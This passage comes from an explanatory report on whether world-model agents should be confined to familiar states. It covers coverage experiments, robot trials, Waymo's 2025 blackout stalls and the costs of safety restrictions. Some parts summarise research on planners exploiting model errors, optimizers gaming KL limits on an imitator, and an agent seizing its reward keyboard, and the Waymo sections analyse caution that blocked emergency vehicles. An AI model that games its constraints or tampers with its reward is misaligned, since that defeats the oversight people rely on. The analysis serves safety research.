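The last two rows matter to the dispute over density. Distance to the nearest data, a rough stand-in for density, was less accurate than any of the three proposed signals. The number of frames was barely better than chance, perhaps because a thousand frames cover a swinging pendulum far better than a varied Atari game. A well-fitted density model might have done better than either. The comparison also uses ordinary recordings, so it doesn't show whether the signals would remain accurate when a planner searches for their mistakes. Scene motion alone identified diverging scenes almost as well as the proposed signals.

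Filling gaps in the data helped the model. Atari games dominate the original dataset, and the 20 tasks with the least data supply only 0.7% of its frames. Sampling every task equally during extra training improved predicted video by 0.88 decibels on average. For the ten tasks left out of training, Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task in several ways and retrained the model. In the next table, the prediction column compares predicted video with repeating the last frame, and the task score runs from 0 to 1.

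| New data | Prediction against a repeated frame (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Standing still | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Seeking predicted hallucination | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.02 | 0.390 |

In the fourth row, the agent imagined several trajectories and carried out the one with the strongest warning signal. This produced more than half the gain that expert data did and needed no expert. But it requires new interaction, and the task scores are averages over only three attempts per task. Data collected while the agent stood still greatly improved the predictions but lowered the task score, so here too better video prediction did not ensure better planning.

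### Rare parts or rare combinations?

"Low coverage" in these experiments mostly means that individual parts are rare, since the tasks with little data often have objects and movements of their own. Within a task, the errors cluster near the edge of the states that the agent visited, which suggests that they come from extreme values more than from unusual combinations of ordinary ones. The ten new tasks also looked unfamiliar. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics on random actions and kept the old encoder, predictions stayed 11.29 decibels worse than a repeated frame. When they retrained the encoder as well, predictions were 2.66 decibels better than a repeated frame.

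Hansen and Wang's own encoder reconstructed images from the old tasks at 38.9 decibels but images from the new tasks at only 17.1. Wan 2.1, an encoder trained elsewhere on far more varied video, reconstructed both at about 36.5. Whether an image is familiar therefore depends on everything the encoder was trained on, which a density threshold fitted only to the robot's logs would not account for.

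The maze is the main exception. A new layout rearranges familiar wall pieces, yet the encoder could replace it with a layout from training. PLDM, whose encoding keeps the image's spatial arrangement, handled new layouts. Hansen and Wang's encoder compresses each frame into 64 codes, all of which depend on the whole image. That difference may explain the result, but nobody has tested the two designs on the same mazes.

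The finding that errors cluster where data are sparse supports caution about unfamiliar parts, but it does not show that a rare combination of familiar parts is equally risky.

### Video models and new sets of objects

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated videos of simple shapes. A model trained on 3 million videos of a ball moving at constant speed had a velocity error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range, close to the measurement limit of 0.010, and 0.427 outside that range. Neither more data nor larger models consistently reduced the error outside the range.

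The test of combinations used scenes in which objects fall and collide. Each scene contained four of eight types of object, so there were 70 possible sets. The smallest training collection had 600,000 videos of six sets, chosen so that every pair of types appeared together in at least one set. When the model was trained on this collection, people judged 67% of its videos of new sets physically implausible. With 6 million training videos of 60 sets, the share fell to 10%.

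The improvement shows that models can learn to handle new sets of interacting objects. But by then the training data covered 60 of the 70 possible sets, and the number of videos had grown with the number of sets, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The starting point is a bigger problem for the objection, because most predictions looked wrong even though every object and every pair was familiar and each set had 100,000 videos.

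Kang, Yue and colleagues attribute the failures to "case-based" generalization, in which a model imitates the most similar training example. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse for no physical reason. When the training data contained red balls and blue squares, a red square could turn into a ball. Such a model might predict what happens on a wet ramp by copying what happened on a dry ramp or a wet street.

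*Apple-π* (2026) finds that more recent video models generally do worse when one physical law has to take over from another than when a single law governs the scene. When a fall ends in a collision, for example, the models often fail to carry the object's final position and speed from the fall into the collision. The survey *World Models* similarly describes video generators as capturing patterns that correlate with physics without enforcing physical laws.

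In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) test recombination over a sequence of tasks. A simulated robot might learn to pick and place a cube, then to close a box, and finally to put the cube in the box and close it. A model built from separate expert networks balanced reuse against forgetting better than conventional methods, but no method fully solved the problem. This is a looser test of the premise, because the models continue to train on the final task. Forgetting is also less of a concern for an offline agent, which can train on all its data at once.

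### Teaching a video model to respond to actions

Supplying actions to a world model in a better way can make it less likely to ignore them. *UniAction* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts a pretrained video model to four kinds of action: forces on objects, camera movements, hand poses and robot poses. It describes each action as a set of elements, each with an identity, such as a particular robot joint, and a position in the image and in time. The model handles those positions with the system it already uses for the video.

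In the main test of UniAction, the researchers kept the first frame and the text prompt fixed, changed the action, and used motion-tracking software to compare the resulting video with the command. The test resembles the one for the expert shortcut, but it also scores whether the response is right. The 410 test conditions included reversed forces and mirrored hand movements. On a scale from 0 to 1, UniAction scored 0.763 for forces, 0.637 for camera movements, 0.412 for hands and 0.652 for robots.

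A standard alternative, which encodes actions separately and feeds them in through cross-attention, scored only 0.068 for hands and 0.086 for robots. Both methods trained on the same 40,000 clips, so data coverage cannot account for the difference. This weakens Hansen and Wang's claim that coverage explains these failures. Training one model on all four kinds of action also beat training a separate model for each, most clearly for forces, where the score rose from 0.544 to 0.763.

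Xue and colleagues also demonstrate two new combinations. In the training clips, every force acts at the first frame. When they applied a force at frame 8 or 24 instead, the object began to move at the right time. The model had learned about later frames from its original video training and about forces from the new clips, but had never been trained on the two together. They also produced three long videos that mix kinds of action, although each training clip contains only one kind. They give no scores for either demonstration, and making an object start to move at the right time is much easier than predicting a collision.

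### Which rare states a model is likely to predict

*AnyGoal* offers a condition under which recombination must work. It divides the dynamics into regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping. Within each regime the dynamics are factored, with one rule for each part of the next state. Suppose the k-th rule is never off by more than ε_k on inputs like those in its training data. If a new situation gives every rule inputs of that kind, the total error is at most

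√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²).

With ten rules and an error of 0.01 each, that is about 0.03, however rare the situation is as a whole. The result resembles MoCoDA's theorem but also requires the model to identify which regime it is in. It assumes that training has found the right rules, and the expert shortcut shows that this is not guaranteed.

The benchmark's own checks do not establish this condition, because they cover the positions of the gripper and the cube separately, while the rule for a grasp depends on both together. In Cube-Diagonal, the gripper and the cube are each at familiar angles, but the grip depends on the angle between them, which is unfamiliar. The contact-rich failures might therefore come from unfamiliar inputs to a rule, or from rules that the models never learned properly. Only the second explanation would count against the premise as its supporters would state it.

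For the delivery robot, the premise is most likely to hold when each condition has its own effect, as with a low battery and a broken streetlight, provided the robot's encoder can still represent the scene accurately. It fails for a slope steeper than any in the logs if the model behaves like those that Kang, Yue and colleagues tested.

The wet ramp falls between these cases because rolling and sliding follow different dynamics. A model that has learned how rain and slope combine could predict the ramp well while the wheels grip. If its training data include sliding only on level ground, its inputs will be unfamiliar once the wheels start to slide on the ramp.

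## Robots and robotaxis in rare situations

Most of the experiments so far took place in simulation, where researchers can control what the data contain. Trials of physical robots and reports from city streets give weaker evidence. They rarely include a measure of how rare a situation was in the training data, or a comparison with a second robot or fleet that faced the same situation under a stricter rule. No source shows that any of the systems below used a density constraint, on states or on actions. Their successes and failures can still suggest how well machines handle new combinations, and the drawbacks of caution when a machine stops to wait for help.

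### Robots given new tasks

A world action model predicts both a robot's next actions and what its cameras will show. In *Riemann-1.0*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2026) describe one trained on more than 200,000 hours of recordings, mostly videos of people using their hands. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of four household jobs, such as stacking colored cubes and putting away kitchenware, and then gave a two-armed robot four jobs not included in the demonstrations. They also tested π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and LingBot-VA, another world action model.

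| Job | Riemann-1.0 | π0.5 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four trained jobs | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Put a cube in a bowl or on a plate | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The same, with colors and order specified | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Put a Rubik's cube in a box | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Put a towel in a basin | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The two cube jobs recombine familiar kinds of object, while the last two involve new objects. Riemann-1.0 succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with the new combinations and 17 of 20 with the new objects. New objects are unlikely to be easier for it than new arrangements of familiar ones, so the difficulty of each job probably mattered more than its novelty. Sun, Pei and colleagues' example of the harder cube job requires the robot to place three cubes in order. If each placement had an independent 80% chance of success, all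 three would succeed about 51% of the time, so the longer task alone could explain the drop from 8 successes to 5.

π0.5 succeeded at 48% of the new jobs and only 36% of the trained ones, which also suggests that the new jobs were easier. Ten trials are too few to support a firm conclusion, since eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

The same study includes a closer comparison on a simulated kitchen benchmark. Riemann-1.0 scored 56.0% on multi-step tasks it had seen in pretraining and 56.3% on those it had not. Four other models also scored about the same on both kinds, with gaps of 1.3 to 5.2 points. But after pretraining, Sun, Pei and colleagues fine-tuned Riemann-1.0 on a set built from the same 50 target tasks used in the test, so the "unseen" tasks were probably missing only from pretraining.

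In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) took a video generator trained on web video and trained it further on about 500 hours of recordings of a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They tested the resulting model, DreamZero, in new places with new objects. On ten tasks from the training data, it completed 62.2% of the steps on average over 80 trials. On ten tasks not in the data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it completed 39.5%, also over 80 trials.

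On the new tasks, the best competing system's score fell from 27.4% to 16.3%, a loss of about 41%, while DreamZero lost 36% of its score. Most of DreamZero's lead on new tasks therefore came from performing better overall. The scores also give credit for partial progress, which overstates how often the robot finishes a task. On a second type of robot, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on 20 tasks whose verbs were missing from the training data, but it finished the task in only 22.5% of 40 trials.

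The competing systems often tried to grasp an object regardless of the instruction. Picking things up was the most common behavior in their data, and they fell back on it in unfamiliar situations. Staying close to common behavior did not prevent failure here because that behavior was wrong for the task.

Ye and colleagues trained one version of DreamZero on 500 hours of varied recordings, and another on 500 hours that repeated 70 tasks many times with similar object positions. The repetitive data cover a few situations densely, so those situations would pass a density threshold. On simple pick-and-place tasks in new surroundings, the version trained on varied data made 50% progress and the version trained on repetitive data made 33%. The standard errors were 6.3 and 4.2 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

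### Generated recordings of new behavior

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, taught a humanoid robot behavior that no operator had demonstrated on it. Their method has four steps:

1. They fine-tune a video generator on recordings of the robot. For the tests of new behavior, these were 2,884 recordings of it picking up and placing objects in one environment.
2. They give the generator a photograph of a scene and an instruction, such as to pour water, and it produces a video of the robot carrying out the instruction.
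3. An inverse dynamics model infers the actions that would lead from each frame to the next.
4. A policy trains on the generated videos and the inferred actions.

Trained with 50 generated videos for each of 14 new behaviors, the robot averaged 43.2% on those behaviors, compared with 11.2% when trained only on the pick-and-place recordings. In new environments, it averaged 28.5% over 13 tasks, compared with 0% when trained only on the recordings. Scores for the 14 new behaviors ranged from 10% for closing a lunchbox to 95% for watering flowers. Some tasks give partial credit, so a robot that picks up a bottle but pours nothing earns half a point.

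For comparison, Jang and colleagues tested the same type of robot on four tasks with 10 to 25 real demonstrations each. Adding generated videos raised its average from 37% to 46.4%. The robot thus did nearly as well on behavior with no real examples as on behavior with a few, although the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty.

Like MoCoDA and ASTRO, DreamGen adds predicted experience to the training data, but its predictions come from a model already trained on ordinary videos of people pouring water and opening doors. DreamZero also benefits from such training because it started from the same family of video generators. "New" in these trials therefore means absent from the robot's recordings, and a density threshold fitted only to those recordings would exclude pouring. The results don't show that a model can predict combinations missing from all of its data.

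The trials also don't test the danger that the restriction was designed to prevent, which is that an optimizer will exploit the model's errors. DreamZero does not search through many action sequences for the one with the best predicted result. It also replaces its predicted images with real ones after each short burst of action, which stops errors from building up. Even so, Ye and colleagues traced most of its failures to wrong video predictions, which the robot then faithfully carried out. A robot that spills water or drops a shoelace can try again, but a defender of the restriction would want to know whether it can predict which new tasks it will fail before letting it try something dangerous. The success rates don't show this.

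*AnyGoal*'s models lost most of their accuracy on new tasks that involved contact, whereas these robots sometimes succeeded at unfamiliar contact with cloth and tools. The extra video probably helped, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

### The San Francisco blackout

In rare situations, a robotaxi can do harm by stopping. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a large area. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was running about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The article says broken traffic lights should be a routine problem for self-driving cars.

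Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic signals by programming them to treat each one as a four-way stop. This turns a rare situation into a familiar one, which critics of density thresholds hope learned models will also do. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's public account of the outage, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and it waited until someone answered.

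The timeline below combines two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. One is from Waymo (2026). SFMTA filed the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Signals start to go dark, and the cars have no notable trouble with them at first |
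| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking the way to a fire |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
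| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more incident reports than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to continue without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and workers had to retrieve it after the rest. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to count stops rather than cars.

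The 1,593 stops do not measure how often the confirmation rule delayed a car. As Waymo points out, the total includes stops caused by congestion and by other drivers, and some had nothing to do with dark signals. The firefighters also found the car at the substation more than two hours before the surge in requests. Waymo does not explain the surge's timing. It began around sunset, so unlit signals on a dark street may have lowered the software's confidence, but that is speculation.

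SFMTA counted 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Seven of them involved blocked transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency warns that it can't easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

No source shows that Waymo's cars used a density constraint. Waymo describes the requests as a cautious way of handling uncertainty, while Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes the cars as programmed to send them at dark traffic lights. The trigger could have been a hand-written rule, a learned estimate of uncertainty, or both. The case is relevant to the objection because the cars had a sound way to handle a rare situation and often used it, but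 some still stopped.

### When rare events arrive together

A check that takes little staff time on an average day can fail when every machine needs it at once. Suppose a company runs 800 delivery robots and employs five people to answer their confirmation requests. Each person answers one request a minute, so together they can handle 300 an hour. The robots send requests only at wet ramps. It rains 1% of the time, and during rain each robot sends one request per hour of driving.

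The fleet averages eight requests an hour over the year, less than 3% of what the staff can handle. But the rain falls on all the robots at once, and at first they make 800 requests an hour. The queue grows until 500 robots are standing still. The other 300 then make requests as fast as the staff can answer them, and a robot waits 100 minutes for each answer.

Doubling the staff would still leave 200 robots waiting for 20 minutes each. But if the robots asked only a third as often, they would make at most 267 requests an hour, and the original five people could keep up. Moderate unnecessary caution can therefore turn brief waits into delays long enough to block traffic across a city.

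Data density does not show whether a rare condition will affect robots one at a time or all at once. Rain could make up 1% of the recorded moments in either case. An engineer who judged the effect of a restriction by how often it applies would estimate the average load correctly but be unprepared for a storm that restricts every robot at the same time.

During the San Francisco outage, other kinds of backup also ran short. SFMTA reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, probably mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Firefighters or police can move a stranded car, but the fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day. The outage also disrupted the mobile phone networks that the cars need for remote help.

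In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Smith also suggests that if a company manages a long queue of requests badly, delays can grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so workers may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car as a separate case would have trouble finding the right order. Smith labels this as speculation about Waymo, though it draws on observations of the wider industry.

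Stopping was also a poor fallback. When Kang and colleagues set their density limit too tightly, the simulated hopper stood still, which was useless but harmless. But a car that stands still in an intersection can block an ambulance. Any rule that makes an agent wait in unfamiliar situations relies on waiting being safe, and waiting can be unsafe in exactly the situations that trigger the rule.

### Whether the checks were worth making

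The confirmation checks may have prevented collisions. At a dark intersection, other drivers may not stop, and police may be directing traffic by hand, as they were on several of the city's main streets that evening. A remote worker might notice something the car had misread.

Whether the checks were overconservative depends on how often the remote workers told a car not to go. If they approved nearly every request, the cars could have crossed safely without asking, but if they refused one in 50, removing the checks would have sent some cars into danger. Waymo's answers to the regulator about the blackout don't include the refusal rate. Most stops ended with the car driving on, but that doesn't show it was safe to continue when the car first stopped.

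The accident record can't settle the question either. If crossing without a check caused one collision in 10,000 crossings, 7,000 crossings would produce 0.7 collisions on average, with about an even chance of none. Maxwell (2026) notes in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that, according to Waymo's data, its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. This supports the company's cautious approach as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of confirmation checks.

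Waymo concluded that its cars had been requesting checks too often. It said it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, and was adjusting them to the fleet's current size. By the end of January 2026, it could notify cars of a blackout in their region so that they would make fewer requests at dark signals. It had also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests, so that staff could respond sooner.

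A single dark signal is ambiguous, since the light might be broken or the camera might have missed it. With the first change, the car knows that the whole district has lost power, so it can expect dark signals. The situation is as rare as before, but the car has better grounds for its prediction and can be less cautious without taking more risk.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and said it had trained more staff for the emergency hotline and begun to rank problems by urgency. According to SFCTA, the company declined to give its ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge it could now handle.

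Officials have mostly responded with rules for emergencies, without deciding whether the cars were too cautious. State regulations approved in April require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and let officials order cars out of an area electronically (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). In July, a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). The utilities commission's first proposed decision after the filings, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), deals with matters such as permits and airport service and has no section on the blackout.

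### Too little caution on the freeway

In 2026, Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake in another uncommon situation. Several drove past closed freeway ramps into construction sites, and the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). One passenger said the car drove through traffic cones and swerved around trucks. Waymo updated its software to handle closures and construction better, and at the end of July it was preparing to return to Bay Area freeways, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

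The return lasted less than four months. On November 17, California ordered the cars off its freeways because of an "imminent hazard". The company connected the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

Self-driving cars commonly encounter freeways, cones and closed lanes. If Waymo's cars had met each of these often but seldom all together, then the system handled a rare combination of familiar parts badly, and a rule against unfamiliar combinations might have kept the cars out. It is unclear from public reports how common such scenes were in Waymo's training data, or whether the fault lay in perception, prediction or planning, so the incidents aren't enough to conclude that a density threshold would have worked.

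It is hard to draw a general lesson from the blackout, because a fleet that had become bolder everywhere would have crossed more dark signals but might also have entered more construction sites. A more cautious fleet would have done less of both. Similarly, in Singh and colleagues' maze, no single strength of constraint suited both the hallways and the rooms. Waymo's blackout fix avoided this trade-off because it changed the cars' behavior only where they had specific information about an outage.

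### Preparing for the next surge

Events other than blackouts can also strand many robotaxis at once. After fireworks on July 4, 2026, heavy traffic trapped dozens of Waymo cars near San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to an incident registry entry, The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A rule about dark traffic signals could not have helped. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

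Some surges are predictable. Before a storm on November 18, Waymo tracked the forecast and reduced its fleet, then paused the service at around 11 a.m. when streets flooded. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Running fewer cars reduces the number of requests and stranded cars, so this approach can work without better driving software. However, people lose the service on a day when they may especially want it.

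A world model could also generate rare road events for training and testing, much as DreamGen generated new behavior for a robot. This might reduce how often a single car needs to ask for help at a dark intersection. But simulating one car would have missed the main problem in December, because most cars could cross most signals. To reproduce the traffic jam, a simulation would have to include hundreds of cars, the remote workers' queue and the phone network. The fixes Waymo described to the regulator in January relied on outage information and faster alerts, not on simulated training.

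To show that training on simulated rare events improves driving, developers would have to compare cars trained with and without those events, because realistic videos alone would not show it. The comparison would preferably be on real roads, which takes a lot of driving. If simulation cut the collision rate at dark signals from one in 10,000 crossings to one in 20,000, each version would need about 240,000 crossings to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. At 7,000 crossings a day, each version would need 34 days like December 20. Engineers therefore have to rely largely on simulated tests for the rarest events, and the reliability of those tests is limited by how accurately the world model predicts such events.

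## What the restriction costs and when it is worth paying

A company whose delivery robots often stop for no good reason will lose customers to one whose robots keep going, so it has a motive to loosen the rule that stops them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes the general argument in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. Anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so the important question is how much a developer has to give up for safety. If keeping reliable control makes systems less efficient, then by default whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient ones. Regulation could prevent this by binding every developer, but Christiano expects it to be hard to enforce within one country and even harder between countries.

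Some developers' published policies show this pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, but the company rewrote that policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main justification was that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. These policies cover the most capable AI models and do not confine agents to familiar states, so they are evidence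 of the pressure but not of its effect on a density threshold.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, the aligned system loses all of its performance, as the hopper nearly did when it stood still under its tightest limit.

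In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates three costs:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned system.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to release.

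AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar division into performance, cost and date.

Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing an aligned system needs to match the unaligned one. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. This measure does not work for an outright ban. If the delivery robot may not use wet ramps, no amount of computing will get a parcel to a customer who can only be reached by a wet ramp.

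Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted, though Leike warns that the products also differed in other ways. A much higher tax can be acceptable for a system that does not compete for customers. If an AI system did the alignment work for each new model at 1% of the model's development cost, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost of that work to only 11% of the development cost.

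### Which costs researchers have measured

The experiments described so far have measured only the performance tax, and mostly for limits on actions or penalties for uncertainty. A strong penalty lowered NEUBAY's average scores, but a penalty raised its score on narrow hopper data. None of these experiments applied a density threshold to states while varying how rare the useful states were, so the size of the tax in the case that critics care about is still conjecture.

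The development tax is also conjecture. Engineers have to fit a density model and choose a threshold, but the benchmark studies report scores, not the hours or money this work takes. For comparison, Leike roughly guesses that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on.

Nobody has measured how much delay familiarity-based safety causes, either. Leike reports that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and that reusing data and code later cut the process to about three. But the delivery company could not shorten its delay by recording more of the same driving. If operators keep avoiding wet ramps, driving on them will be just as rare in ten more years of logs, and the threshold will still rule it out.

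The tax might even grow as robots improve, whereas Christiano would count a method as a success if its overhead, as a share of the total, fell toward zero as systems became more powerful. With 50 independent conditions, a threshold of one in a thousand forbade 72% of the operators' own driving. If better sensors let the robot distinguish 100 such conditions, moments with only one particular condition present would make up 0.03% of the record, which is below the threshold. The rule would then permit only moments with no condition at all, which are 0.6% of the record.

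### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the robot meets an unfamiliar situation and can either act or stop. Stopping costs 1, perhaps for a late parcel, and an error costs 200. In 95% of unfamiliar situations the model predicts well, and acting carries an error risk of 0.1%. In the other 5% the risk is 30%. The average costs are:

- Always acting: 0.95 × 0.001 × 200 + 0.05 × 0.3 × 200 = 0.19 + 3.00 = 3.19
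- Always stopping: 1
- Acting only in the predictable situations: 0.19 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24

The blanket rule costs less than a third as much as having no rule, even though 95% of its stops are unnecessary. It wastes 0.76 per situation, which the company can save only if it can tell the two kinds of situation apart.

A check that lets the robot act in every predictable situation beats the blanket rule of always stopping if it catches at least three-quarters of the dangerous situations. A check that stops the robot in half of the predictable situations has to catch about 87% of the dangerous ones. A check that can't tell predictable situations from dangerous ones at all is worse than always stopping, however often it lets the robot act.

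The ranking depends on the cost of an error.

| Cost of an error | Always act | Always stop | Act only when predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 3.19 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 31.90 | 1 | 1.95 |

If the loss from an error is less than about 3.3, always acting is best. Between 3.3 and 1,000, acting only in predictable situations is best. Above 1,000, the robot should stop even in those situations, because the expected loss from a 0.1% risk of error is greater than the loss from stopping. Always stopping is better than always acting when the loss from an error is above about 63.

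That last figure matters for the competitiveness argument. Suppose an error costs 200 in total, but the company pays only 20 and injured pedestrians bear the rest. The company would then pay 0.32 if the robot always acted and 1 if it always stopped. It would profit by dropping the rule, even though the total cost to everyone would rise from 1 to 3.19. Making the company liable for the full 200 would remove this motive even if the robot did not improve.

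The harm from stopping can change too. When many machines stop at once, as robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout, any one of them can block an ambulance. If the harm from a stop exceeds 3.19, the blanket rule is worse than no rule.

### Accurate predictions of unacceptable outcomes

The calculation assumes that the company knows which outcomes count as errors. But as with the pedestrians on wet ramps, the robot may accurately predict an outcome that people wouldn't accept.

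Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, argue informally from a more extreme example. An operator rates an agent by typing a number on a keyboard. In one model of the world, the reward is whatever number someone enters, while in another it is the operator's satisfaction. Both models fit all the ordinary data, and more of it would not show which is right, but they predict different rewards if the agent seizes the keyboard.

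Combining two acceptable behaviors may also produce an unacceptable one, even when the physics of the combination is predictable from the parts. People might tolerate a robot that drives fast along an empty sidewalk or slowly past a school gate, but parents would be right to object if it drove fast past the gate. The same physics governs its wheels in each case, so even a model with perfectly factored dynamics would not reveal the problem.

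If nobody complained during 12 independent moments on wet ramps, the true complaint rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. After 5,000 such moments without a complaint, the limit is 0.06%. This uncertainty seems a better argument for density thresholds than prediction error, because it remains even if the model is perfect. The argument assumes that people were watching and able to complain. The uncertainty also gives the company a reason to ask residents what they object to and put the answers into the reward, which might make the threshold unnecessary.

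### Optimization and permanent mistakes

In the calculation, 5% of the unfamiliar situations a robot happens to meet are dangerous, but model exploitation by the planner can raise that share. Suppose a check catches 90% of the dangerous situations and never stops the robot unnecessarily. With a 5% share, the average cost is 0.54, well below the cost of always stopping. That advantage disappears if the share rises to 12%. At 30%, the average cost is 2.21, so the company would have been better off always stopping the robot.

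Limits on actions have a similar weakness. Developers often keep a new policy statistically close to a model that imitates a trusted person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an optimizer can exploit odd actions that the imitator is too uncertain to rule out. Suppose the person would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that always takes that action has an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real policy, but its divergence from the imitator is only ln 100, or about 4.6, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

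The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the person would do. If the imitator is pessimistic enough, staying close to it restricts the agent at least as much as staying close to the person's own policy would. But there may be no policy that stays close to the imitator, and people may have to keep supervising the agent indefinitely.

Some errors also prevent the agent from doing better later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without other information, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Critics of density thresholds can reply that a factored model supplies such information, but the agent cannot safely test that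 information by trying an action.

Average losses can hide this danger, as in the example of the lever that might destroy the robot. A 0.1% risk of error is small for one delivery, but over 1,000 independent deliveries the chance of at least one error is 63%.

### Asking a person

An agent that can ask for help has a third option besides acting and stopping. In the invented example, a person who could always tell the two kinds of situation apart would be worth up to 0.76 per question, beyond which the agent would do better to stop.

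Cohen and Hutter designed an idealized agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor, who could be a human or a policy known to be safe. It limits neither states nor actions by their density. At each step:

1. It ranks its world models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among those models.
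3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. If the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's own worst case plus a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst case is zero.

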